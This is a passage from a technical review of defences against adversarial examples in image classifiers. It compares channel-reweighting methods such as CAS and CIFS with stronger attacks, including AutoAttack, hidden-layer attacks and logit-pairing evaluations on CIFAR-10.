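- softmax: m_i = exp(g_i / T) / Σ_j exp(g_j / T), with T = 1

For three channels with relevances of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, the multipliers are as follows.

| Relevance | Sigmoid | Softplus | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

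The sigmoid lets positively relevant channels through and shuts off negatively relevant ones. Softplus also shuts off negatively relevant channels, but scales the others roughly in proportion to their relevance. Softmax multipliers must add up to one, so raising one channel's relevance lowers the multipliers of the others. The ratio between two channels' multipliers depends only on the difference in their relevance, so softmax nearly shuts off a negatively relevant channel only if other channels have much higher relevance.

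### The attacked cat under CIFS

With k = 2, the sum includes both "cat" and "dog", so the relevances are (1.0 − 0.5, 0.5 + 0.5, −0.5 + 1.0) = (0.5, 1.0, 0.5). Softmax turns them into multipliers of about (0.27, 0.45, 0.27).

| Softmax mask | "Cat" logit | "Dog" logit | Lead of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| k = 1, verdict "dog" | −0.19 | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| k = 2 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

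The lead of "dog" shrinks from 0.30 to 0.08 mainly because the multipliers add up to one, which makes all the activations smaller. Comparing with k = 1 is more informative because the multipliers in that mask have the same sum. Using one class makes the lead almost five times as large, because it treats the auxiliary prediction as certain. Using two classes keeps the evidence for both, so a wrong prediction does much less harm. "Dog" still scores highest here, and CIFS relies on the trained later layers to do better.

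The example also shows a weakness of the top-2 mask, which treats the third channel, the one the attack changed, exactly like the first. Yan and colleagues wanted to suppress channels like the third because they count against "cat", but this one also supports "dog", one of the two classes in the sum. A top-2 mask mostly suppresses channels that support neither leading class. If an attack works by making an image's activations resemble those of another class, as PGD appears to do in undefended networks, the mask leaves much of that change in place.

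With only two classes, k = 2 includes both, so the mask would be the same for every image. In a ten-class network, the mask depends on which two classes score highest. For instance, if the top two were "cat" and "dog", the mask would keep the channels for fur and ears and drop those for wheels.

### Testing the idea behind CIFS

Yan and colleagues designed the three functions to test the hypotheses that suppressing negatively relevant channels improves robustness and that making the remaining channels active in proportion to their relevance improves it further. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each mask and attacked each model with PGD-20.

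| Mask | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|
| None | 46.64% |
| Sigmoid | 49.87% |
| Softplus | 50.38% |
| Softmax | 51.23% |

The channels changed as intended. In the unmasked network, the roughly 212 least relevant channels for "airplane" had average activations above 0.1 on a scale where the strongest channel is 1. With the sigmoid mask, most channels after the 100th were below 0.05. With the softplus or softmax mask, the network relied on a few highly relevant channels, and most others became irrelevant to the prediction.

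With the softmax mask, accuracy under attack also rose for the weakest classes, by 5.6 points to 22.3% for "cat" and by 3.3 points to 28.8% for "deer".

Yan and colleagues conclude that their results confirm both hypotheses. All three masks gain more than three points, which is reasonably good evidence that masking has some benefit. The evidence for proportional scaling is much weaker. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a point, as large as the difference between sigmoid and softplus. The three functions also differ in scale and in how strongly they concentrate the activations, and either difference could explain softmax's small lead.

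The test also does not establish that the over-activated channels caused the original network's errors. Each row in the table describes a separately trained network whose weights adapted to its mask, so a channel that was negatively relevant without the mask may have a different role with it. A more direct test would suppress those channels in the original network, leave its other weights unchanged, and attack it again. Yan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they can explain only intuitively why adjusting the channels helps.

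### One, two or three classes

The choice of k has a clearer effect. Yan and colleagues first measured where the true class ranks when PGD-20 attacks an unmasked, adversarially trained ResNet-18. The true class had the highest score for 46.62% of images, was among the top two for 71.71%, and was among the top three for 81.60%. A mask based on the top two classes therefore has a good chance of including the true class even after a successful attack.

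They then trained CIFS with each value of k and ran two versions of the PGD-20 attack. One targeted only the auxiliary predictions, and the other could also target the final prediction.

| Measurement | Mask from top 1 | Mask from top 2 | Mask from top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.63% | 83.86% | 83.49% |
| Auxiliary accuracy, attack on auxiliary | 47.24% | 48.72% | 47.59% |
| Final accuracy, attack on auxiliary | 47.24% | 54.96% | 55.39% |
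| Final accuracy, attack on both | 47.24% | 51.23% | 49.91% |

With one class, all three results under attack are identical. Yan and colleagues infer that once an attack fools the auxiliary classifier, the final prediction is wrong too, as in the example. The gain over the unmasked network with one class is only 0.6 points.

With two classes, when the attack targets only the auxiliary prediction, the final prediction is right for about 6% more images than the auxiliary one. Yan and colleagues say that the mask has "purified" these images, but the attack may have failed on the final prediction because a perturbation built to fool one classifier often doesn't fool another. When the attack can target both predictions, accuracy falls from 54.96% to 51.23%, which is still four points higher than with one class.

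Using three classes worked slightly less well than using two against the attack on both. Yan and colleagues think the third class adds too much irrelevant information. With a linear auxiliary classifier, using all ten classes (k = 10) would give every CIFAR-10 image the same mask.

Clean accuracy moves in the opposite direction, from 87.63% with one class to 83.86% with two, compared with 84.56% without CIFS. CAS, which also uses one class, raised clean accuracy too in Bai and colleagues' tests. A mask that strengthens the model's prediction does little harm on clean images, where the prediction is usually right, but under attack the prediction is wrong about half the time.

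### Where the gain comes from

In its standard form, CIFS masks the last two residual blocks. The auxiliary classifier is a small two-layer network for the earlier block and a linear layer for the later one. β is 2, and the softmax mask uses the top two classes. In these experiments, the attacker could also choose how much weight to give each prediction, and the results use the most damaging choice.

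| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.56% | 55.11% | 46.62% | 45.95% | 44.72% |
| With CIFS | 83.86% | 58.86% | 51.23% | 50.16% | 48.70% |

The gains range from 3.8 to 4.6 points across the four attacks, with none of the large jumps that CAS showed against CW. CIFS adds little computation, increasing the time for one epoch of adversarial training from 166 to 172 seconds.

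Masking z alone, by applying CIFS only at the last block, raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 1.8 points, to 48.45%. Applying CIFS only at the block before raised it by 0.6 points, and applying it at both blocks raised it by 4.6. So more than half of the 4.6-point gain depends on correcting the activations before they reach the last block as well as after it. Yan and colleagues suggest that two masks refine the activations progressively. With CAS, however, masking two blocks did slightly worse under PGD-20 than masking only the last.

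The auxiliary classifiers need enough weight (β) in the loss to be reliable, but too much leaves the final prediction undertrained. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 48.10% at β = 0.1, peaked at 51.23% at β = 2, and fell to 45.00% at β = 100.

How well CIFS works depends on the form of adversarial training it is combined with. It raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 47.64% to 51.68% with friendly adversarial training, but lowered it from 50.27% to 46.13% with TRADES. This difference counts against Yan and colleagues' description of channel adjustment as independent of the training strategy. On SVHN with plain adversarial training, the gain was 1.7 points.

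### Later measurements and variants

Two later papers retrained CAS and CIFS for comparison with their own methods: *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The next table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 beside the original ones.

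| Measured by | PGD-20, adversarial training alone | Change with CAS | Change with CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* | 44.33% | +6.2 points | +5.2 points |
| Bai and colleagues | 46.50% | +2.4 points | Not tested |
| Yan and colleagues | 46.62% | −1.3 points | +4.6 points |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 49.12% | +0.9 points | +2.2 points |

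Yan and colleagues' negative result for CAS comes from an attack that concentrated on the auxiliary classifier. In the other rows, gains are smaller where the baseline is stronger. Four papers are too few to establish a trend, but some of the benefit may come from compensating for a poorly tuned or overfitted baseline. The baselines differ by 4.8 points, more than most of the gains.

Gonçalves and colleagues found that neither CAS nor CIFS helped on CIFAR-100, where PGD-20 accuracy was 25.17% with plain adversarial training, 24.83% with CAS and 25.14% with CIFS. A defence that builds its mask from the predicted class would plausibly struggle there, because the prediction is wrong for about three quarters of attacked images. In their CIFAR-10 tests, both methods lowered clean accuracy, from 85.04% to 82.45% with CAS and 80.62% with CIFS, so the increase that Bai and colleagues saw doesn't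 always appear.

*Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* proposes EWAS, a finer mask that gives each position in a channel's grid its own multiplier. The reasoning is that scaling down a whole channel also discards useful information. The multipliers are again the auxiliary weights for a single class. EWAS reached 64.84% accuracy under PGD-20 and 82.35% under CW, with 84.73% clean accuracy.

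These results are hard to believe. The gap between the two attacks means CW missed successful perturbations for at least 17% of the images. PGD-20 was also barely stronger than one-step FGSM, which left accuracy at 65.78%, although the two differed by almost 17 points on the network without EWAS. Both findings suggest that the mask made successful perturbations harder for the attacks to find.

EWAS performed best when the auxiliary loss had a weight of 0.01. With a weight of 1, accuracy under PGD-20 fell to 47.45%. If the attack used the same joint loss as training, a small weight also meant that the attack hardly targeted the auxiliary classifier.

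CAS and CIFS try to make the activation profiles of natural and attacked images more alike, but EWAS made them less alike. If EWAS's robustness were genuine, it would show that a network can be robust without closer profiles. The attack results are doubtful, so this is weak evidence either way.

Gonçalves and colleagues' own module, A3, works without choosing a class. It learns to divide the channels into two groups for each image, then multiplies one group by a number f between 0 and 1 and the other by 1 − f. During training, the module also produces a version with the scaling reversed, which amplifies the channels. A loss term penalises the network if the normal version gives worse predictions than the reversed one.

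A network trained with A3 was also tested without the scaling. Under PGD-20, accuracy was 49.12% for plain adversarial training, 51.56% for the A3 network with the scaling off, and 58.66% with it on. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, the figures were 44.28%, 46.72% and 47.28%. Most of the gain under AutoAttack therefore came from the trained weights, and rescaling the activations at test time added only about half a percentage point.

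## Do the gains from reweighting survive stronger attacks?

Most of the gains from CAS and CIFS do not survive stronger attacks. In one evaluation, CAS lost its advantage when the attack concentrated on an auxiliary classifier. CIFS keeps little of its advantage if both networks stop training at their best checkpoints. In an independent test with AutoAttack, networks trained with either method were slightly less robust than a network trained with plain adversarial training.

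### Attacking the auxiliary classifier

In a network with CAS, an attacker can target the final prediction or the auxiliary predictions that select the masks. Yan and colleagues attacked both, using the loss

L = 1/(1 + β) · CE(final) + β/(1 + β) · average CE(auxiliary)

and letting the attacker choose β. At β = 0 the attack ignores the auxiliary classifiers, and as β grows without limit it ignores the final prediction. Their ResNet-18 had two CAS modules, so they also attacked each auxiliary classifier on its own. The table gives the accuracy of the final prediction on CIFAR-10.

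| What the attack targets | PGD-20 | CW | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final prediction only (β = 0) | 88.45% | 88.52% | 88.24% |
| Mostly the final prediction (β = 0.1) | 61.36% | 85.51% | 62.40% |
| Mostly the auxiliary predictions (β = 2) | 49.76% | 54.94% | 50.62% |
| Both auxiliary classifiers only | 47.06% | 48.31% | 46.55% |
| First auxiliary classifier only | 45.29% | 44.18% | 43.22% |
| Second auxiliary classifier only | 87.87% | 87.79% | 87.72% |
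| Network without CAS | 46.62% | 45.95% | 44.72% |

When an attack targets only the final prediction, CAS is 88.45% accurate. This is higher than the network's clean accuracy of 86.73%, so the attack was less effective than leaving the images unchanged, and the result is weak evidence of robustness. A saturated softmax can't fully explain the attack's failure, because CW works on the logits directly and did no better. For many images, the gradient must have pointed in the wrong direction.

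The enlarged margins can produce such gradients. As in the three-channel example, the true class's lead in the final output can grow until the auxiliary classifier switches, so an attack that follows the final loss moves away from the switching point.

The same effect can turn a mistake into a correct answer. Suppose the network labels a cat image "dog" because its activations are (2.0, 1.0, 2.2). With the mask for "dog", "dog" leads by 4.8. Raising the first channel to just under 2.2 increases this lead to 4.95, so an attack that maximises the loss would push in this direction. But if the step overshoots to 2.3, the auxiliary classifier switches to "cat", and the final prediction is correct by a wide margin.

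The first auxiliary classifier receives activations that no mask has altered, so its gradient doesn't have this problem. The second receives activations that the first mask has changed, which probably explains why attacking the second classifier alone achieves almost nothing.

Under the strongest attack in each column, the network with CAS is 1.3 to 1.8 points less robust than the one without it. On SVHN, Yan and colleagues found a similar loss of about two points.

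### The case for CAS

Bai and colleagues' main results come from attacks on the joint loss, and the two groups nearly agree about these attacks. At β = 2, which Bai and colleagues used in some of their tests, Yan and colleagues also found that CAS improved accuracy under PGD-20, by about three points. The two groups disagree about attacks that use a better loss.

Bai and colleagues also attacked the auxiliary classifier alone. It kept 47.99% accuracy under PGD-20, about 1.5 points more than the 46.50% kept by the final layer of a network without CAS. The other paper found a loss of 1.3 points. Bai and colleagues used a single CAS module and trained for 200 epochs instead of 120, and either difference could explain part of the disagreement.

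Enlarged margins can also misdirect an attack when one of the two logits in the margin has a much larger gradient than the other, because the attack then mostly follows the larger gradient. To avoid this, the Margin Decomposition (MD) attack uses some of its steps to target each logit separately. Bai and colleagues ran MD on ResNet-18 networks with and without CAS.

| Training method | Without CAS | With CAS, attack on the auxiliary loss | With CAS, attack on the joint loss |
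|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 43.35% | 46.27% | 49.56% |
| TRADES | 48.47% | 53.51% | 55.53% |
| MART | 46.99% | 49.89% | 55.75% |

CAS keeps an advantage of 2.9 to 5.0 points, which is the best evidence for it from a white-box attack designed for large margins. But the table also supports the criticism of the joint loss, because attacking the auxiliary loss alone was more effective in every row, by up to 5.9 points. The joint-loss results in the paper's main comparison therefore probably overstate CAS's robustness.

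With AutoAttack, the gains were smaller.

| Training method | Last checkpoint, without → with CAS | Best checkpoint, without → with CAS |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 41.90% → 44.74% | 46.58% → 47.40% |
| TRADES | 47.46% → 48.38% | 48.28% → 48.40% |
| MART | 45.45% → 46.39% | 47.06% → 48.45% |

CAS is ahead in all six comparisons, but at the best checkpoints its gains are only 0.8, 0.1 and 1.4 points, compared with 2.4, 4.2 and 3.3 points under PGD-20. The 0.1-point gain, for TRADES, is too small to distinguish from chance. Bai and colleagues conclude that the improvement is real and substantial, but "substantial" is hard to defend at the best checkpoints.

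AutoAttack normally uses only a network's final scores, and Bai and colleagues don't state whether they adapted it to the auxiliary classifier. AutoAttack found many perturbations that PGD on the final prediction misses, since accuracy fell to 44.74% instead of staying near 88%. A version aimed at the auxiliary classifier might find more.

Some of their other checks are less informative. Two attacks that average gradients left CAS with 53.20% and 56.47% accuracy, but PGD-20 had already reduced it to 48.88%, so both were weaker than PGD-20 on this network. Accuracy also falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows, from 79.15% at 2/255 to 2.48% at 32/255, which they take as proof that the gradients are sound. This rules out a complete failure of the attack, but an attack that worked on only some of the vulnerable images would also succeed more often with a larger budget.

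### CIFS under the same attacks

CIFS does much better than CAS when the attacker can choose the target. Yan and colleagues' ResNet-18 with CIFS had 52.64% accuracy under PGD-20 on the final prediction alone and 51.23% under the most damaging choice of β. That is a drop of 1.41 points, compared with 43 for CAS, so the gain from CIFS doesn't seem to come from misleading gradients of this kind. One likely reason is that its mask keeps the evidence for two classes, so the final margin doesn't suddenly change sign when the auxiliary classifier changes its top prediction.

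The gain also shrinks under stronger attacks but doesn't disappear. Yan and colleagues tested the last checkpoints with Square Attack and the self-adjusting version of PGD, two components of AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | Without a mask | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.00% | 42.70% | 46.20% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.20% | 46.55% | 49.75% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 40.60% | 39.30% | 42.10% |

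They used only 2,000 of the CIFAR-10 test images because Square Attack needs many queries. With that sample, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 2.2-point gain on ResNet-18 would be weak evidence by itself. The similar gains in the other two rows make chance a less likely explanation. But they left out two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the true accuracies may be lower for all the networks, and not necessarily by the same amount.

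Adding CIFS to TRADES also remains harmful under PGD-100, lowering accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%. This is worse than plain adversarial training without any mask (44.72%). Yan and colleagues report this result without explaining it.

### How much of the gain is reduced overfitting?

All the results for CIFS so far come from the end of training, when an adversarially trained network has usually lost some of its robustness. Yan and colleagues also report results for the best checkpoints, where the comparison looks very different. The table shows how many points each mask added to or subtracted from robust accuracy.

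| Mask, network and dataset | Attack | Measured by | Change at the last checkpoint | Change at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFS, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD-100 | Yan and colleagues | +4.0 | +0.3 |
| CIFS, WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD-100 | Yan and colleagues | +4.4 | −2.1 |
| CIFS, ResNet-18, SVHN | PGD-100 | Yan and colleagues | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| CAS, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD-100 | Yan and colleagues | −1.5 | −3.8 |
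| CAS, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Bai and colleagues | +2.8 | +0.8 |

On the ResNet-18, more than nine tenths of the CIFS gain under PGD-100 disappears when the networks are compared at their best epochs instead of their last. Accuracy peaked at 49.47% without CIFS and 49.76% with it, then fell to 44.72% and 48.70% respectively by the last epoch. CIFS therefore barely raised the peak but prevented most of the later decline.

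This pattern is even clearer in the wider network. Without CIFS, it reached 54.17% and then dropped to 47.08%, while with CIFS it went from 52.03% to 51.51%. If training is stopped at each network's best result, the one without CIFS is therefore the better choice. (The paper's main text gives 48.74% for the wide network with CIFS, but that figure is for the ResNet-18.)

Yan and colleagues suggest that suppressing redundant channels reduces the network's effective capacity. Lower capacity leaves less room to memorise the training perturbations, which would explain why the network overfits less, and it may also lower the peak the network can reach. This explanation fits both rows for CIFAR-10, but it is much less specific than the original idea that attacks over-activate certain channels and the mask corrects them. Many other restrictions on a network might reduce overfitting without involving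 the channels that attacks change.

They argue that comparing last checkpoints is reasonable because networks overfit when trained for too long. But on the ResNet-18, early stopping gives almost the same robustness without an extra module.

On the ResNet-18, the best-checkpoint gain from CIFS was 1.3 points under PGD-20 and 1.7 under CW, but only 0.3 under PGD-100. The PGD-100 figure is the most relevant because the other two attacks are weaker on the network without CIFS.

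### An independent test

Gonçalves and colleagues retrained both methods and tested them with the complete AutoAttack. Their comparison also includes Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023. FSR splits the activations into robust and non-robust parts, then passes the non-robust part through a small extra network instead of discarding it. The reasoning is that even unreliable activations contain some useful information about the class.

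| ResNet-18 with adversarial training | PGD-20, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra module | 49.12% | 44.28% | 21.26% |
| CAS | 50.02% | 43.40% | 20.12% |
| CIFS | 51.30% | 43.65% | 20.41% |
| FSR | 51.45% | 45.92% | 21.94% |

CAS and CIFS improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 but lowered it under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, so their gains under PGD-20 were misleading in this experiment. FSR performed almost the same as CIFS under PGD-20 but still improved accuracy by 1.6 points under AutoAttack.

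Gonçalves and colleagues were promoting their own module, so they had an interest in showing that older modules work badly, but they report a gain for one of those, FSR. CAS also did not beat the baseline in Yan and colleagues' tests, so two groups have found that it makes an adversarially trained network less robust.

The evidence for CIFS conflicts, with a gain of 2.2 points in one AutoAttack test and a loss of 0.6 in the other. Differences between the baselines may explain much of this. Gonçalves and colleagues trained for 100 epochs instead of 120, with the same cuts in the learning rate, and their baseline was 2.5 points better under PGD-20. It had probably overfitted less by the end of training, which would have left CIFS less to correct. The earlier test also omitted two attacks, which may have contributed to the different results.

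CIFS therefore probably adds little or nothing to a well-tuned adversarially trained ResNet-18. FSR may add a point or two, though an attack that targets how it splits activations could reduce that gain, as attacks on the auxiliary classifier reduced CAS's.

### Removing weak or random activations

Some older defences delete activations without using a class prediction, so they have no auxiliary classifier for an attacker to fool. k-winners-take-all keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. Stochastic activation pruning keeps values at random, with larger values more likely to stay.

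Both make gradients unreliable in other ways. For example, a network might keep only the largest of three activations, with the same class weights as before. At (2.0, 1.0, 1.9) it keeps the first, and the logits are 2.0 for "cat" and −1.0 for "dog". If the third activation rises to 2.1, the network keeps that one instead, and the logits become −1.05 for "cat" and 2.1 for "dog". But at the starting point, a small change in the third activation has no effect on either logit, so its gradient is zero and gives PGD no information about the slightly larger increase that would change the label.

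An attacker can average the gradient over many nearby points, including some on the other side of the jump. Against stochastic pruning, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws of the network. Bai and colleagues trained both defences on CIFAR-10 and ran these attacks against them.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW | Attack that averages gradients |
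|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, keeping 20% | 76.48% | 50.72% | 46.84% | 16.72% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 79.13% | 46.35% | 46.65% | 19.98% |

Under PGD-20, k-winners-take-all looked better than CAS, which had 48.88% accuracy. Averaging the gradients cut the accuracy of k-winners-take-all by two thirds. These measurements come from researchers proposing a competing defence, but others had already broken both methods with adaptive attacks.

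*MeanSparse* (2024) also removes some of the variation in activations, but it works on a network that has already finished adversarial training. For each channel, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. It then inserts the following operation before every activation function:

- if a value is within ασ of μ, replace it with μ;
- otherwise, leave it unchanged.

The same α applies throughout the network. With μ = 1.0, σ = 0.4 and α = 0.25, every value between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes 1.0, so a perturbation that moves a value from 1.02 to 1.07 has no effect on the next layer. Replacing these values with the mean should do little harm to accuracy on natural images if small variations around the mean carry little information about the class. *MeanSparse* presents the method as a way to gain robustness without giving up clean accuracy.

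The operation can also amplify changes. If a perturbation moves a value from 1.09 to 1.12, the output goes from 1.00 to 1.12, four times the original change. Inside the band the gradient is zero, which raises the same concern as k-winners-take-all. A convincing test would therefore use a smooth approximation of the operation to compute gradients, then test the resulting images on the real network.

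### Combining the predictions of many layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere* turned its finding about early layers, that attacks on the full network barely affect their predictions, into a defence. This keeps the activations as they are but reads a prediction from several layers. It has three parts:

1. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each, and gives them to the network together.
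2. A linear classifier on each of several hidden layers turns that layer's activations into class scores.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers. For each class, it outputs the third-highest value that is left.

CrossMax is meant to stop one or two fooled layers from determining the result. The proposed defence had a claimed robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Encouragingly, large perturbations towards a class also looked to people like objects of that class, as they often do for robust networks.

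Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and found that the loss surface around individual images was full of spikes. Fixing the random noise made it much smoother but left a local minimum where gradient descent could get stuck.

They also tested whether the original attack could find adversarial examples that were known to exist. They retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the attack found one for only 60% of images. This showed that the attack was too weak to measure the defence's robustness.

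For their own attack, they computed perturbations on a version of the network that averages the layers' scores instead of applying CrossMax, then transferred them to the real defence. The next table shows the results of this and some further changes at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
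| PGD on the averaging version, transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax from the attack brought the largest improvement over plain PGD on CIFAR-10. In the attack on CAS, the attacker also got a better gradient by ignoring the last steps of the computation. The evaluation used only 100 test images, and the standard deviation over ten runs was about two points for most attacks. That uncertainty is small compared with the fall from 61.8% to 11.3%.

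Zhang and colleagues tested only the networks they could train with the public code. The larger and adversarially trained versions were not public, and the result doesn't rule out that those have some robustness. But the result does show that AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robust accuracy by 50 points.

The attack in the first version of this evaluation had a bug. Each stage measured its perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total could grow to many times the allowed size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. The corrected evaluation saves its attacked images, and a separate program checks them against the defence.

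### Attacks through hidden layers

The attack on the auxiliary classifier in CAS can be extended to any network, because an attacker can add auxiliary classifiers to a network built without them. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) had already reported that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks are still highly vulnerable to attack.

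Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, turned this into an attack on the images themselves. Their method has three steps:

1. Freeze the defended network and train a small linear classifier on the output of each block.
2. Choose one hidden classifier and combine its logits h with the network's own logits s.
3. Follow the gradient of a loss on the combined logits, and test the resulting image on the original network.

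The combination divides each set of logits by its own margin, so that neither dominates just because its numbers are larger:

u = β · s / margin(s) + (1 − β) · h / margin(h)

β is now the weight on the network's own logits, and the attacker tries several values of it. Once the hidden classifier gives a wrong label, the attack switches to the network's own logits alone. For most defences, the most useful hidden classifier was the one on the second-last block. This is just before the last stage of computation, where CAS and CIFS usually intervene.

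Yu and colleagues compared the attack with AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 defences. The attack reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on all 20, and needed at most 6,000 forward passes per image instead of 8,300. The table shows a few of these defences, with the accuracy that each one's developers originally reported.

| Defence | Originally reported | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
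| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.04% | 63.26% | 60.04% | 59.97% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.98% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.70% | 73.13% | 36.45% | 35.24% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% |
| Manifold regularization | 77.68% | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.22% |

The attack through hidden layers hardly changes the results for adversarial weight perturbation and TRADES, which is some reassurance that AutoAttack's figures for ordinary adversarial training are close to the truth. Using hidden layers helped the attack more against the last three defences, whose large gains under PGD were mostly false, but AutoAttack had already exposed most of those false gains.

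Neither CAS nor CIFS was among the 20. Both come with trained auxiliary classifiers, so an attacker could skip the first step. Yan and colleagues' choice of β gives the attacker some of the same advantage, but it doesn't rescale the logits, and rescaling matters for a method that enlarges margins.

Yu and colleagues tried to make the hidden classifiers robust too, by adding classifiers to the blocks of a WideResNet-32-10 and training them adversarially together with the network. Accuracy under their attack rose only from 41.05% to 41.26%, though clean accuracy rose by four percentage points. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that an auxiliary loss without a mask doesn't make a network more robust.

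The best results on CIFAR-10 are much higher than anything these masks have achieved. The highest AutoAttack accuracy in Bai and colleagues' tests was 48.45%, for MART with CAS. The network with adversarial weight perturbation in the table above had reached about 60% by November 2020, using extra unlabelled images. According to Zhang and colleagues, a claimed accuracy of about 72% was close to or above the state of the art by 2024. Some of this gap comes from using networks larger than ResNet-18 and training data beyond CIFAR-10, so these figures don't compare the methods directly. But the gap is many times larger than the one or two points that reweighting channels might still add.

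## Can training keep the activations from moving?

Training can make attacks move the activations much less, but the networks whose activations move least aren't the most robust. Early versions of this training improved robustness to strong attacks little or not at all. The better recent versions mostly recover some of the clean accuracy that networks lose in adversarial training.

Unlike a channel mask, a penalty on displacement acts only during training. The finished network has no extra component that could make an attack fail without adding robustness, so AutoAttack usually measures its robustness accurately.

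### What the penalty would guarantee

The general loss adds a multiple of the squared displacement to the usual cross-entropy:

CE(p(x′), y) + λ · ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖²

Here p(x′) contains the network's probabilities for the attacked image, and λ is the penalty's weight. The cross-entropy term is essential because, without it, training could eliminate the displacement by giving every image the same activations, and the network couldn't distinguish between classes.

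If every x′ within the budget moves z by less than the lower bound, no attack within that budget can succeed on that image. For the cat in the three-channel example, the bound is 1.27.

Training can't guarantee that every allowed perturbation leaves the activations z nearly unchanged, because it computes the penalty only for the perturbed image x′ that its attack finds. PGD might find an image that moves z by 0.4 and miss another that moves it by 1.5. The usual training attack is more likely to miss the larger shift because it maximizes cross-entropy rather than the displacement of z. Even a true bound for every training image wouldn't cover the test images.

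The penalty also applies to harmless movement. Raising the cat's second channel by 2 adds 4 to the squared displacement but leaves the gap between "cat" and "dog" unchanged. The shortest move that produces a tie between the two adds only 1.62.

### Smaller numbers, same robustness

A network can reduce the penalty without becoming more robust. If training multiplies every entry of z by 0.1 and every weight in the last layer by 10, the logits stay the same for every image, so every attack works as well as before, but the squared displacement falls by a factor of 100. For the cat's move to the tie, it falls from 1.62 to 0.0162. The penalty does not account for the distance needed to change the label, which also shrinks, from 1.27 to 0.127.

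Weight decay, which penalises large weights, somewhat discourages this. A more direct remedy is to compare directions instead of positions, using the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between z(x) and z(x′). This distance doesn't change when all the activations shrink by the same factor, so it is 0.176 for the cat's move to the tie at either scale.

The cosine distance can also shrink without the network becoming more robust. Suppose the network adds a fourth channel that equals 20 for every image and has zero weight for both classes. The logits don't change, but both activation vectors now point mostly along the new channel, and the cosine distance drops to 0.002.

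Subtracting the average activation over all images before measuring the angle would close that loophole, as would dividing the squared displacement by the typical squared distance between the activations of natural images from different classes. A network could still lower this ratio by adding variation to the activations that the last layer ignores, so a falling penalty alone does not show that the network is robust.

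### Logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, applies the penalty to the logits s instead of z:

CE(p(x), y) + λ · D(s(x), s(x′))

D is a distance, normally squared. Comparing logits avoids penalising changes in z that the last layer ignores. It doesn't remove the scale problem, because dividing all the logits by 10 cuts the penalty a hundredfold without changing any predicted label. The cross-entropy term limits this shrinkage, since smaller logits make predictions less confident. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) writes the logit scale as a separate factor in the pairing term and treats the method partly as logit regularisation.

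Kannan and colleagues claimed that adversarial logit pairing achieved 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks at 16/255, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced that accuracy to 0.6% with an attack that made the network output the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

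An existing kind of attack was enough to break the defence when run for more steps. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the defence's own evaluation code already lowered accuracy significantly, and the final attack ran for up to 1,000 steps. Plots showed that the loss around individual images was sometimes bumpier than for an undefended network, with a dip close to the image, so gradient descent needed more steps to get out of the dip.

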